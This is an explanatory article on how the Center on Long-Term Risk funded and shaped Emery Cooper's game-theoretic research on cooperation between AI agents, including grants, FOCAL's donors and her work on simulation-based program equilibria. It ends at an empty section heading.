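# The Center on Long-Term Risk's support for Emery Cooper's research on cooperation between AI agents

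## The people, the organisations and the problem they study

Emery Cooper studies how AI agents with different goals could come to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, employed her when she began one of the papers she later published while at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. No known public document records a CLR grant for her work at FOCAL.

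The lab and the charity are separate organisations that came to the same problem from different directions. They are easy to confuse because one of the lab's leaders also advises the charity, and both use much the same vocabulary.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wants to reduce risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks. These are futures in which a large share of all sentient beings live in intense misery with no way out. CLR's staff write in their *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* that such a future would most likely involve transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to fundamentally change society. They add that most of their research effort goes into studying conflict between AI systems.

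Two AI systems can end up in a ruinous conflict even if each faithfully serves its own owner. Suppose they have to divide a resource, and each binds itself to demanding well over half before it can see that the other has done the same. Neither can then back down. CLR hopes to work out how such situations arise, and then to persuade AI developers to adopt measures that prevent them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still works on the subject. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), one of its two main agendas is to get AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, an approach to bargaining that came out of work by two FOCAL researchers. The other concerns the malicious personas that language models sometimes pick up in training. CLR also runs the CLR Fund, which uses donations to make grants to people outside its staff.

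CLR started in July 2013 with an all-volunteer staff, and for years it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. It was called the Foundational Research Institute until it announced its present name in March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the Foundation ceased operations in 2025. The Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry shows that the British charity was registered slightly earlier, on 7 July 2021, and lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" as a previous name. A payment from 2020 or 2021 may therefore appear under the Foundation's name even if CLR's staff decided on it.

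### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

FOCAL is a younger organisation, a lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The university announced it in February 2022 and said that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer would move from Duke University that autumn to lead it. Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* says the lab will study how to make AI systems cooperate with each other and with humans, and names two founding donors, neither of them CLR. Conitzer said at the time that independent AI systems did not yet meet very often, but that he expected such encounters to become much more common.

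Conitzer states the aim more exactly on his Future of Life Institute profile page, *Vincent Conitzer*. He wants to create foundations of game theory that suit advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which several parties each pursue their own ends and the result depends on what all of them do. Its standard assumptions fit people and firms, but Conitzer argues that designers can make AI agents quite unlike people, and that some of the differences could prevent outcomes that are bad for everyone. He adds that researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs become less reliable when agents differ in these ways.

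In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk on the lab's work, Conitzer (2023) gave a comic example of what can go wrong. Two sellers on Amazon used pricing algorithms for the same book about the genetics of flies. One algorithm set its price at a little over 0.99 times the competitor's, and the other at roughly 1.27 times. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, and the book reached some 24 million dollars before anyone stepped in. Nobody lost much, but the "flash crash" of 2010 was more serious. Interacting trading algorithms played a major part in it, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent in a very short time.

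### The three researchers

Cooper works on game theory and the theory of rational choice. At CLR in 2022 she worked mainly on "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that by acting well according to other agents' values we make it more likely that agents elsewhere in the universe act well according to ours. She was also extending an earlier paper, *Robust Program Equilibrium*, about computer programs that play games on people's behalf. The extension became *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which examines what programs can achieve if they run each other before they act. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) concerns an agent whose choice is linked to a prediction or to the choice of someone who thinks alike. It examines whether such an agent, while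 counting only what its choice causes, can still do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The paper proposes that the agent take seriously that it may itself be a simulation.

Caspar Oesterheld wrote the earlier paper that Cooper set out to extend. He is FOCAL's assistant director and the adviser the two organisations share. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page, he was a researcher there from 2016 to 2018. He and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements.

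Conitzer works on computational game theory and the ethics of AI. In earlier research with Yuan Deng, he studied disarmament in games, where players take turns verifiably giving up options, each in the hope that the other will follow. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out the lab's research agenda and is the best single guide to what connects these papers.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

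The agenda uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as its standard example. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

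If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is one point better either way, so the row player does not have to guess what the column player will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The column player faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

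An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The table shows that this game has only one, which is mutual defection. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. Choosing at random between the two options does not create another equilibrium, because any probability a player puts on cooperating lowers that player's expected payoff.

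This is a dilemma because rational players end up at mutual defection, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves no player worse off and at least one player better off. (Some papers in this field also include the case in which everyone does exactly as well as before.) Mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection. The outcome with payoffs 4 and 0 is not, since one player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that has a Pareto improvement.

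The minimax payoff measures how badly the others can punish a player. It is the lowest payoff to which they can hold someone who knows their strategies and responds as well as possible. Written out for player *i*, it is

min over the others' strategies of ( max over *i*'s own actions of *i*'s payoff ).

Suppose the column player cooperates with probability *q*. The row player's best response is to defect, which yields 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. The column player minimises this by setting *q* to 0, so the row player's minimax payoff is 1. By symmetry, the column player's is also 1. Cooper and colleagues call a set of payoffs individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because it gives each player 3, which is two points more than the minimax payoff. A player stands to lose those two points if the other can make cooperation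 conditional.

Most current AI systems do not cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they have only the game itself to go on. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave the game to nine language models, ten times each. Eight defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the group, which chose more or less at random.

Giving each system good goals is not enough either. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a variant of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent values that overall quality, as we would want it to, but also gets a bonus of 4 for picking the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets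 10. From any shared level above 0, an agent that goes one step lower loses one point of quality and gains two points of bonus. The agents therefore keep undercutting each other, and the only equilibrium has both at 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. The same argument works with more quality levels, so the bonus, which is the flaw in the agents' goals, can be as small as one likes relative to the scale.

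The usual solution is to repeat the game. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. If each round counts for γ times as much as the round before, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). With the payoffs in the table, cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, which is a low threshold.

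Conitzer and Oesterheld do not think this fully solves the problem. Some games happen only once, and they give nuclear war as an example. Repeating a game also creates many equilibria, good and bad, with no rule for choosing among them. Cooperation of this kind can also be fragile. In a model that Conitzer built with Catherine Moon, players on a social network hear about each other's defections. As conditions in the model changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation went suddenly from everyone to no one.

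A binding contract would work too, if someone could enforce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players would commit to cooperate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this case is easy because everybody agrees that both would defect without a contract, and therefore that the contract is an improvement. In games with several equilibria, each side may expect to get the one it prefers, and then there may be no contract that both would sign.

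### What is different about AI agents

Software agents can come closer than people to showing each other how they will decide. If two AI agents can read each other's code, or run it to see what it does, one agent's cooperation can depend on the other's, even in a game they play only once. A player who switches to a program that defects can't count on the other to cooperate, which removes the temptation in the table above. This is the setting of the paper that Cooper began at CLR.

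Software is also easy to copy. Two people may well send near-identical agents into the same negotiation, because they bought the same product or because their agents run on the same language model. Each agent might then reason that its counterpart will probably make the same choice it does, so the only likely results are that both cooperate or both defect. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether this reasoning is sound. Some favour defecting because one agent's cooperation does not cause the other to cooperate. Copied software might face this question routinely, though people seldom have to.

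An AI agent usually acts for somebody who can change its instructions. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who trust their representatives' skill and would by default tell them to play the game as well as they can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could jointly give different instructions and be certain of doing no worse, without predicting how the representatives would have played under the default instructions. Where such instructions exist, both sides can accept them even if they disagree about who would have come out ahead.

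## What the Center on Long-Term Risk paid for, and what others paid for

CLR supported Cooper's research mainly by employing her. It also gave grants to several people who work on the same problems, and its staff advised the donor that provided most of FOCAL's founding money. As far as the public record shows, CLR's own money directly funded her work only through her employment.

### Cooper's years at CLR

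Cooper first came to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as a summer research fellow in 2020, according to its list of former fellows. CLR reported in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that the fellowship programme, then in its first year, led directly to at least four hires. Cooper was probably one of those hired.

By the end of 2021, Cooper was one of CLR's three research leads. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the leads set their own research priorities and those of their teams. Jesse Clifton led a group and Daniel Kokotajlo had a research assistant, while Cooper worked alone. CLR was therefore paying her a salary to research questions she largely chose herself.

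Her main question in 2022 was how far evidential cooperation in large worlds should change which problems people work on. The argument treats our own choices as evidence of what distant agents who reason much as we do will choose. A possible conclusion is that everyone who accepts the argument should maximise the same "compromise utility function", an impartial weighted sum of the values of all these agents:

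U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here *uᵢ* is what agent *i* values, and *wᵢ* is the weight given to it. The result depends very little on the values of whoever computes the sum.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2022, Cooper worked on how to construct this function. The answer depends on assumptions about decision theory and anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our own existence and position in the world. Someone who counts only what an act causes will mostly reject the argument, because our acts have no effect on agents that far away. Cooper also looked at what the argument implies for the design of AI. CLR's staff connected this to their main subject, writing that if the argument is right, it becomes much more important that AI systems cooperate well with agents whose values differ from their own.

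The paper on programs that simulate each other was a smaller part of her job. CLR listed it as forthcoming work by Cooper and Oesterheld, under the working title *Towards >2 player epsilon-grounded FairBot*, and Cooper planned to finish it in 2023. It came out in December 2024 with Conitzer as a third author, and all three were listed as affiliated with Carnegie Mellon. CLR paid for the beginning of the project, but there is no public account of how much work remained when she left.

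In 2022 Cooper also studied agents that follow evidential decision theory but have limited insight into their own reasoning, and did some related work on anthropics. Her later paper on causal decision theory and simulated agents covers a similar subject. CLR's review doesn't mention that paper, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

Much of Cooper's work was still unpublished at the end of 2022. CLR judged that its researchers outside Clifton's group had made moderate progress, and said that Cooper and Kokotajlo had many ideas they still had to write up. Some of the work was for internal use. CLR also withholds much of its research because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. Cooper's publication list is therefore a poor guide to the work her CLR salary paid for.

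CLR's reviews of 2021 and 2022 do not give that salary. For 2022, CLR planned to spend an average of 236,000 Swiss francs a month. Its staff at the time amounted to about fourteen full-time positions, so the budget was roughly 17,000 francs, or 18,000 dollars, per position per month. That figure includes rent, events and administration, so it is not an estimate of anyone's pay. Still, a year of one researcher's work probably cost CLR at least as much as its largest grants to individuals.

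CLR had also paid for earlier stages of this research. It counts *Robust Program Equilibrium*, which Cooper set out to extend, among its own publications from around the time it employed Oesterheld. According to the same review, a significant part of the conceptual work behind Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements was done at CLR before 2019.

Cooper probably left CLR in 2023 or the first half of 2024, but none of CLR's reviews or team pages gives a date for her move to FOCAL. She was on the staff when CLR published its plans for 2023. In the review of that year, Clifton, by then executive director, reported that three staff members had left. He named only Stefan Torges, the director of operations, and mentioned departures among the community-building staff, so it is unclear whether Cooper was one of the three. An undated CLR team page no longer lists her. The page must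 date from around the end of 2023 or later, because it includes a community manager who had only just started when Clifton wrote the review. It probably predates the 2024 summer fellowship, because the latest summer fellows it lists are from 2023.

CLR was short of money during part of this period. At the end of 2022 it cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, so that its reserves would cover six months of spending. A year earlier, its reserves had covered nearly nine months. No source connects the budget cut with Cooper's departure for a university lab where her two co-authors worked.

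### The CLR Fund

The CLR Fund could in principle have supported Cooper after she left, since individuals, charities and universities can apply. A small group of managers awards its grants by simple majority. They do not fund CLR or its affiliated projects, because of the conflict of interest, and they cap a university's overhead charges at 10 per cent of a project's direct costs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants, the latest from March 2026. None names Cooper, FOCAL or Carnegie Mellon as the recipient. Three recipients are anonymous, so the list can't completely rule anyone out, but CLR classifies two of those grants as support for study and the third as career support, rather than as research grants.

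The rules do not explain why FOCAL is missing. It is not a CLR project, and the fund supports university research. The fund's largest grant, 251,060 dollars in 2021, went to the University of Michigan for Michael Wellman's work on designing bargaining agents. The managers disagreed about that project's merits before deciding it was "a bet worth taking". FOCAL may never have applied, or may not have needed the money.

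Cooper is one of the fund's grantmakers. She replaced Lukas Gloor as a manager in 2021 and stayed on after leaving CLR's staff. The page lists her among the deciding managers for 33 of the 46 grants, in two cases only for the later payments. Because a majority is enough to approve a grant, the list doesn't show how she voted on any of them.

Several of the grants went to people whose research is close to hers:

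| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Paid | Cooper among the deciding managers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | Graduate studies in computer science | 100,000 USD | August 2021 | Yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | Graduate studies in computer science | 144,579 USD | June 2020, November 2020, March 2022 | For the third payment only |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | Release from teaching, for research on safe Pareto improvements | 15,277 USD | September 2023 | Yes |
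| Sung En Chiang | Research on cheating in safe Pareto improvements | 2,000 GBP | September 2024 | Yes |

Oesterheld's grant is the closest the fund has come to funding FOCAL. He was still a doctoral student at Duke University when the managers gave him $50,000, then another $50,000 to extend the support. They expected the money to free up time for research and let him visit important collaborators more often. They thought this would be especially valuable because he was likely to move to FOCAL, a new lab at Carnegie Mellon that focused on his research priorities. They also cited his publications and his commitment to CLR's mission. The lab was therefore one reason to support him, but the grant was for his studies. FOCAL received none of the money, though it may have benefited indirectly if he had more time for research.

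Treutlein's grant paid for a master's degree at the University of Toronto. He had once worked for CLR, and two of the three managers who approved the initial award had worked with him. They disclosed this, said they had carefully considered the potential conflict of interest, and noted that the third manager was also in favour. They gave the same explanation for a grant to another former employee, Tobias Pulver. They argued that grants within their existing network were particularly cost-effective, but said they were also spending time getting to know other applicants.

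Oesterheld had also worked at CLR, but the published reasons for his grant include no such discussion. By the end of 2022 he and Cooper were writing a paper together. It isn't clear whether they had begun by August 2021, when the fund paid him, so their collaboration may not have been a conflict at the time. Mentioning his earlier employment would have been consistent with what the managers did in the other two cases.

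Sauerberg had been a CLR summer fellow in 2022. Clifton's review describes him and Oesterheld as outside researchers who worked with CLR in 2023 on how to make one kind of safe Pareto improvement credible. Sauerberg, at the University of Texas at Austin, and Oesterheld, at Carnegie Mellon, published their joint paper on the subject in November 2026. Here the fund paid for an early part of research that a FOCAL researcher is still pursuing. Chiang's much smaller grant went to the same topic.

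CLR could also make a grant from its general budget, outside the fund. Its legal purposes include supporting individuals and organisations that carry out research, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry. No such grant to Cooper or Carnegie Mellon appears in CLR's reviews of 2021 and 2022. One might be listed in the accounts CLR files as charity number 1195079, although charities may report grants to individuals as a single total.

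### Who pays for FOCAL

FOCAL started with two gifts. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, gave 500,000 dollars. The foundation dates this grant to 2021–2025 and describes it as support for setting up the lab, which also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. On its *Announcements* page, the foundation calls this its first major grant and says that the Center for Emerging Risk Research would provide another 3 million dollars.

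The Center for Emerging Risk Research became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. It committed 15 million dollars to the Cooperative AI Foundation in May 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *Polaris Ventures*, and 3 million to Carnegie Mellon that September. The foundation's 500,000 dollars probably came out of the 15 million, in which case nearly all of FOCAL's founding money came from this one donor.

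CLR began advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research on grants in 2021, and it reported that the donor made both commitments partly on CLR's recommendations. Three CLR employees then formed a transition team to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Lewis Hammond, a CLR summer fellow that year, joined them. CLR also wrote that it had "helped set up" FOCAL, but the only specific help it described was its advice on the 3 million dollars.

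CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of the recommendations it made as an adviser, but it had not managed to compare causes and interventions systematically. It had mostly looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network, which may be why the same few names recur in the records of all these organisations.

The same donor also funded CLR. At the end of 2021, CLR said that it was in a good financial position primarily because of the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and that it might face serious difficulties without continued support. The entry for *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation among the donor's past grantees. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded CLR in 2013 and was its co-executive director, later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures. He sat on CLR's board at the end of both 2021 and 2022.

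The donor committed the 3 million dollars directly to Carnegie Mellon. CLR gave advice, but the donor decided whether to take it, and CLR could not have spent the money on anything else. CLR deserves part of the credit for FOCAL's existence because it had some influence. Even so, the 3 million dollars should be counted as the donor's spending rather than CLR's when adding up what CLR spent on Cooper's research.

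The phrase "in part" leaves unclear how much CLR's advice mattered. Macroscopic Ventures names conflict as one of its main concerns and cooperative AI as a way to reduce it, so it may well have found Conitzer without CLR's help.

### What the papers acknowledge

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, and these acknowledgements are the best evidence of who paid for particular work. In the paper on programs that simulate each other, Cooper and colleagues thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund for financial support. Tallinn co-founded Skype, and his fund is an account at the charity Founders Pledge from which he recommends grants. Oesterheld also had a doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute.

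The paper mentions CLR separately, as Cooper's employer when she began the project. This matches CLR's own review, which listed the paper as work in progress two years before it came out. Together, the two documents are good evidence that CLR paid for the early work, but they provide no evidence that it was still paying when she finished. The acknowledgement names donors without amounts, so it is unclear which of the three paid Cooper's salary at the lab, or whether more than one did.

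The decision theory paper lists no funder in its opening pages. Its latest publicly recorded version is the revision Cooper and colleagues submitted in November 2024.

CLR made one direct contribution to research at FOCAL, though not to a paper of Cooper's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), whose authors include Oesterheld, Treutlein and Conitzer, thanks CLR and its research engineer Maxime Riché for "compute support", meaning help with the computing for the experiments. It also thanks Cooper for discussion. Oesterheld and Conitzer thank the same three donors for funding as in the simulation paper, and other authors had support from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. CLR's help was in kind, and there is no figure for its value.

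*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a paper on safe Pareto improvements, also thanks Cooper and Sauerberg for helpful discussions. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship paid for Oesterheld's work. The acknowledgement is evidence that Cooper discusses the subject, but it doesn't make her an author of research on it.

FOCAL's main donors have hardly changed since. The lab's researchers thanked the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and Tallinn's fund in a paper on language models and similarity that Kundu and colleagues published in August 2026. Jiayuan Liu, Emanuel Tewolde and Conitzer thanked the same three in *Coopshift*, a study published that October of how further training affects cooperation in language models. The foundation's original grant period had ended by then, so either it had renewed its support or the researchers were thanking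 it for work it had already paid for.

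## Cooperation between programs that simulate each other

In a paper that Cooper began at CLR, she and her colleagues work out which outcomes AI agents can reach if each can run the others' programs before it acts. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain nearly every outcome that game theory allows in this setting. Without one, they can sustain fewer, and no program that relies on simulation alone can fully make up the difference.

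### Program games and exact copies

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the others and then outputs an action. Researchers have proposed this setting several times since the 1980s, and they usually start with a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

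The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz turned this into a folk theorem in 2004. A set of payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the program game exactly when the players could produce it by choosing their strategies independently and it gives each at least their minimax payoff. The programs play the agreed strategies if everyone has submitted the agreed code, and punish anyone who hasn't.

That includes some lopsided outcomes. One player might always cooperate while the other does so only 60 per cent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The first player has no better option, because any other program would reduce its payoff to 1. Oesterheld told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), that he has mixed feelings about such theorems because they show that a great many bad outcomes can be stable, as well as good ones.

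Comparing code is also very brittle. Suppose one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs have the same policy, but they defect against each other. An extra space in one program is enough to cause the same failure.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed using proofs instead. Its basic program searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, despite the apparent circularity, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both programs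 would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove the statement, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This method still works when the programs' code differs by stray spaces, but it requires proving things about the opponent, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Running the network is much easier, which is the main reason Cooper and colleagues turned to simulation.

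### Oesterheld's program for two players

The obvious program runs its opponent and copies the result. If both players submit this program, each program runs the other, which runs the first again, so neither ever outputs anything.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a program that sometimes cooperates without looking at its opponent. It does so with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated action. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chance that the process is still going after *t* levels is (1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. On average there are (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players, who both cooperate.

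It also gives the other player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and with the payoffs used earlier the opponent expects

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

This rises with *p* as long as ε is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply. In the repeated game, cooperation required each round to count for at least 1/3 as much as the one before. The two conditions match if we read 1 − ε as the weight on the next round. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

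Filan objected that the program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, when it could defect and get a payoff of 4. Oesterheld was not sure how bad this is, because a player who knows the theory might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and sometimes a program that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the first would then do worse against the second. He agreed, though, that in a tournament full of hastily written programs, one should mostly try to exploit them.

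### Why a third player breaks it

With three players, the natural extension is to simulate both opponents and cooperate if both do. Each of those simulations starts two more with probability 1 − ε. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the tree of simulations goes no deeper than *t* levels. A program stops immediately with probability ε, so *f*(0) = ε. Otherwise both branches have to end within the remaining *t* − 1 levels, which gives

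*f*(*t*) = ε + (1 − ε)*f*(*t* − 1)².

If ε is below 1/2, the probability that the programs finish never rises above ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.1, it goes from 0.1 to 0.109 to 0.111 and then hardly changes, so the programs fail to finish about 89 per cent of the time. Raising ε above 1/2 solves this problem, but the programs then act blindly more than half the time.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which it does so for ε up to 1/3. A player in that game can punish everyone at once by defecting, so nobody needs to know who defected first. The method fails when the punishment has to target a particular player, because a program that simulates player 2 and observes a defection may only be seeing player 2 punish player 3.

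### Simulating a whole history

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Their program works as follows:

1. It takes a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. This count, *T*, is its "time step".
2. If *T* is 0, it acts immediately, like a player in the first round of a repeated game.
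3. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, at all the earlier time steps. It does this by passing on the sequence with some of the first numbers removed.
4. It chooses its action in response to the simulated history, for example by cooperating unless somebody has defected.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the program is at time step 3. If it removes one number before passing on the sequence, the simulated programs are at step 2. Removing two puts them at step 1, and removing three puts them at step 0, where they act without simulating anyone. The tree can't go deeper than three levels, however many players there are. A simulated program can't tell that it is in a simulation, because its sequence doesn't show how many steps come after its own.

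In the first version, all the real programs receive the same sequence, so they behave exactly like players in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. This leads to a folk theorem. If the players could achieve certain payoffs on average by coordinating their actions, and each player would get strictly more than their minimax payoff, then some set of these programs reaches those payoffs in equilibrium for a small enough ε. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour makes no difference, which removes the main weakness of the exact-copy approach.

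The shared sequence matters because a simulation can't reproduce an opponent's private random draws. If a simulated program reads private random numbers, the algorithm records this instead of the program's action, and the other programs can punish it. Filan thought it would be hard to get people to accept this, since players may regard their private randomness as their own business. Oesterheld agreed and said that in some games private randomness might be harmless and need no punishment.

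The algorithm is impractically slow if run as described. Three programs at time step 10 would each trigger more than a million simulations, and the expected running time is infinite for small ε. Nearly all of those simulations are duplicates, since only three different ones exist at each earlier step, 30 in total. A program that stores each result and reuses it has a finite expected running time. That time grows only polynomially in 1/ε if the rule for responding to the history is quick to compute.

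Two related constructions use an outside device to coordinate the simulations. In one of them, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the players jointly simulate their situation and prove that the resulting game is equivalent to a repeated game with discounting. Cooper and colleagues' programs achieve roughly the same result without an outside device.

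DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 paper on commitments to disclose private information is closer still to Cooper and colleagues' work, and Clifton was at CLR. Its programs also simulate all opponents, and a shared device makes every branch stop at the same depth. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem too. But their programs can read the others' randomisation probabilities directly, and need only two responses: playing the agreed strategy or punishing. Cooper and colleagues' programs observe one action at a time, so they need the longer history.

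### What changes without shared randomness

If there is no common sequence, each program has to use its own and pass it to all its simulations. The history it constructs is then consistent but may differ from the other programs' histories. A player might have defected in one program's history while everyone has cooperated in another's.

This does no harm in games with "additively separable" payoffs, where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In Cooper and colleagues' example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other.

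Suppose player 2 defects with probability *q*. Defecting is worth 8 instead of 3, so the expected gain is 5*q*. Each of the other programs detects it with probability at least *q*(1 − ε). Player 1 then takes 3 away, and player 3 stops cooperating, which costs player 2 another 3. The net gain is at most

5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε),

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. It doesn't matter whether the two punishments happen together, since their costs simply add up. Cooper and colleagues prove that the folk theorem holds for all games of this type, for payoffs the players can reach without coordinating their random choices.

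Their second example is about three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves nothing for those who cooperated, but at most two can succeed, with lower-numbered pirates going first. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, the lawyer enforces a fair split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. If only one pirate hires a lawyer, the lawyer can't stop a defector.

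With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain cooperation, because any two of them can limit the third to a payoff of 9. Without it, pirate 1 can profit by using a program that checks the number just after the one that fixed its time step and defects if that number is below 3/4. This number stays the same throughout another program's simulations, so each of the other pirates detects her defection either at every step or not at all. Each detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other detecting pirate and of what pirate 1 actually does.

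| | Pirate 1's expected gold |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 10 |
| She defects with probability 3/4, and the others hire lawyers when they detect it | 10.75 |
| She defects with probability 3/4, and the others defect when they detect it | about 10.66 |

The lawyers fail because both pirates have to hire one simultaneously, which happens only 9/16 of the time. Defecting to punish her doesn't work either, because she is first in line and always keeps her 14.

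### The limit for all simulation-based programs

Better programs can sustain outcomes that Cooper and colleagues' own program can't. In one two-player game, the first player has 3 dollars to keep or send. Money sent doubles to 6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns 4. Their program can't sustain the outcome in which the first player sends the money and the second returns 4. If the first player simulates the second once and sends only if the simulation returns the money, the second player can keep all the money a quarter of the time and expect 2.25 dollars instead of 2. If the first player runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the money, the second player can't gain by keeping it all, however often it does so.

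Even so, Cooper and colleagues find a general limit on programs that use the others only by running them, against each other or against other simulation-based programs. Without shared randomness, every such program is effectively at some time step and can only detect deviations that begin at an earlier one. This result excludes programs that respond to bad behaviour by never halting.

In the pirate game, that makes cooperation impossible. Suppose pirate 1 defects at step *t* and all later steps, where *t* is the latest step she reaches with probability at least 3/4. An unpunished defection gains her 4 pieces of gold, while a successful punishment costs her only 1. To deter her, pirate 2 must therefore reach step *t* + 1 or later with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect in the same way from step *t* + 1, and deterring him would require pirate 1 to reach step *t* + 2 or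 later with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of *t*. Simulation alone therefore can't achieve the full result of Tennenholtz's theorem.

Exactly which equilibria it can achieve is still an open question. For two players, the negative result does not rule out a large class of efficient outcomes. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might reach these outcomes by simulating each player several times at the earliest steps and once at later ones, but they have not proved that it does.

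### How realistic the assumptions are

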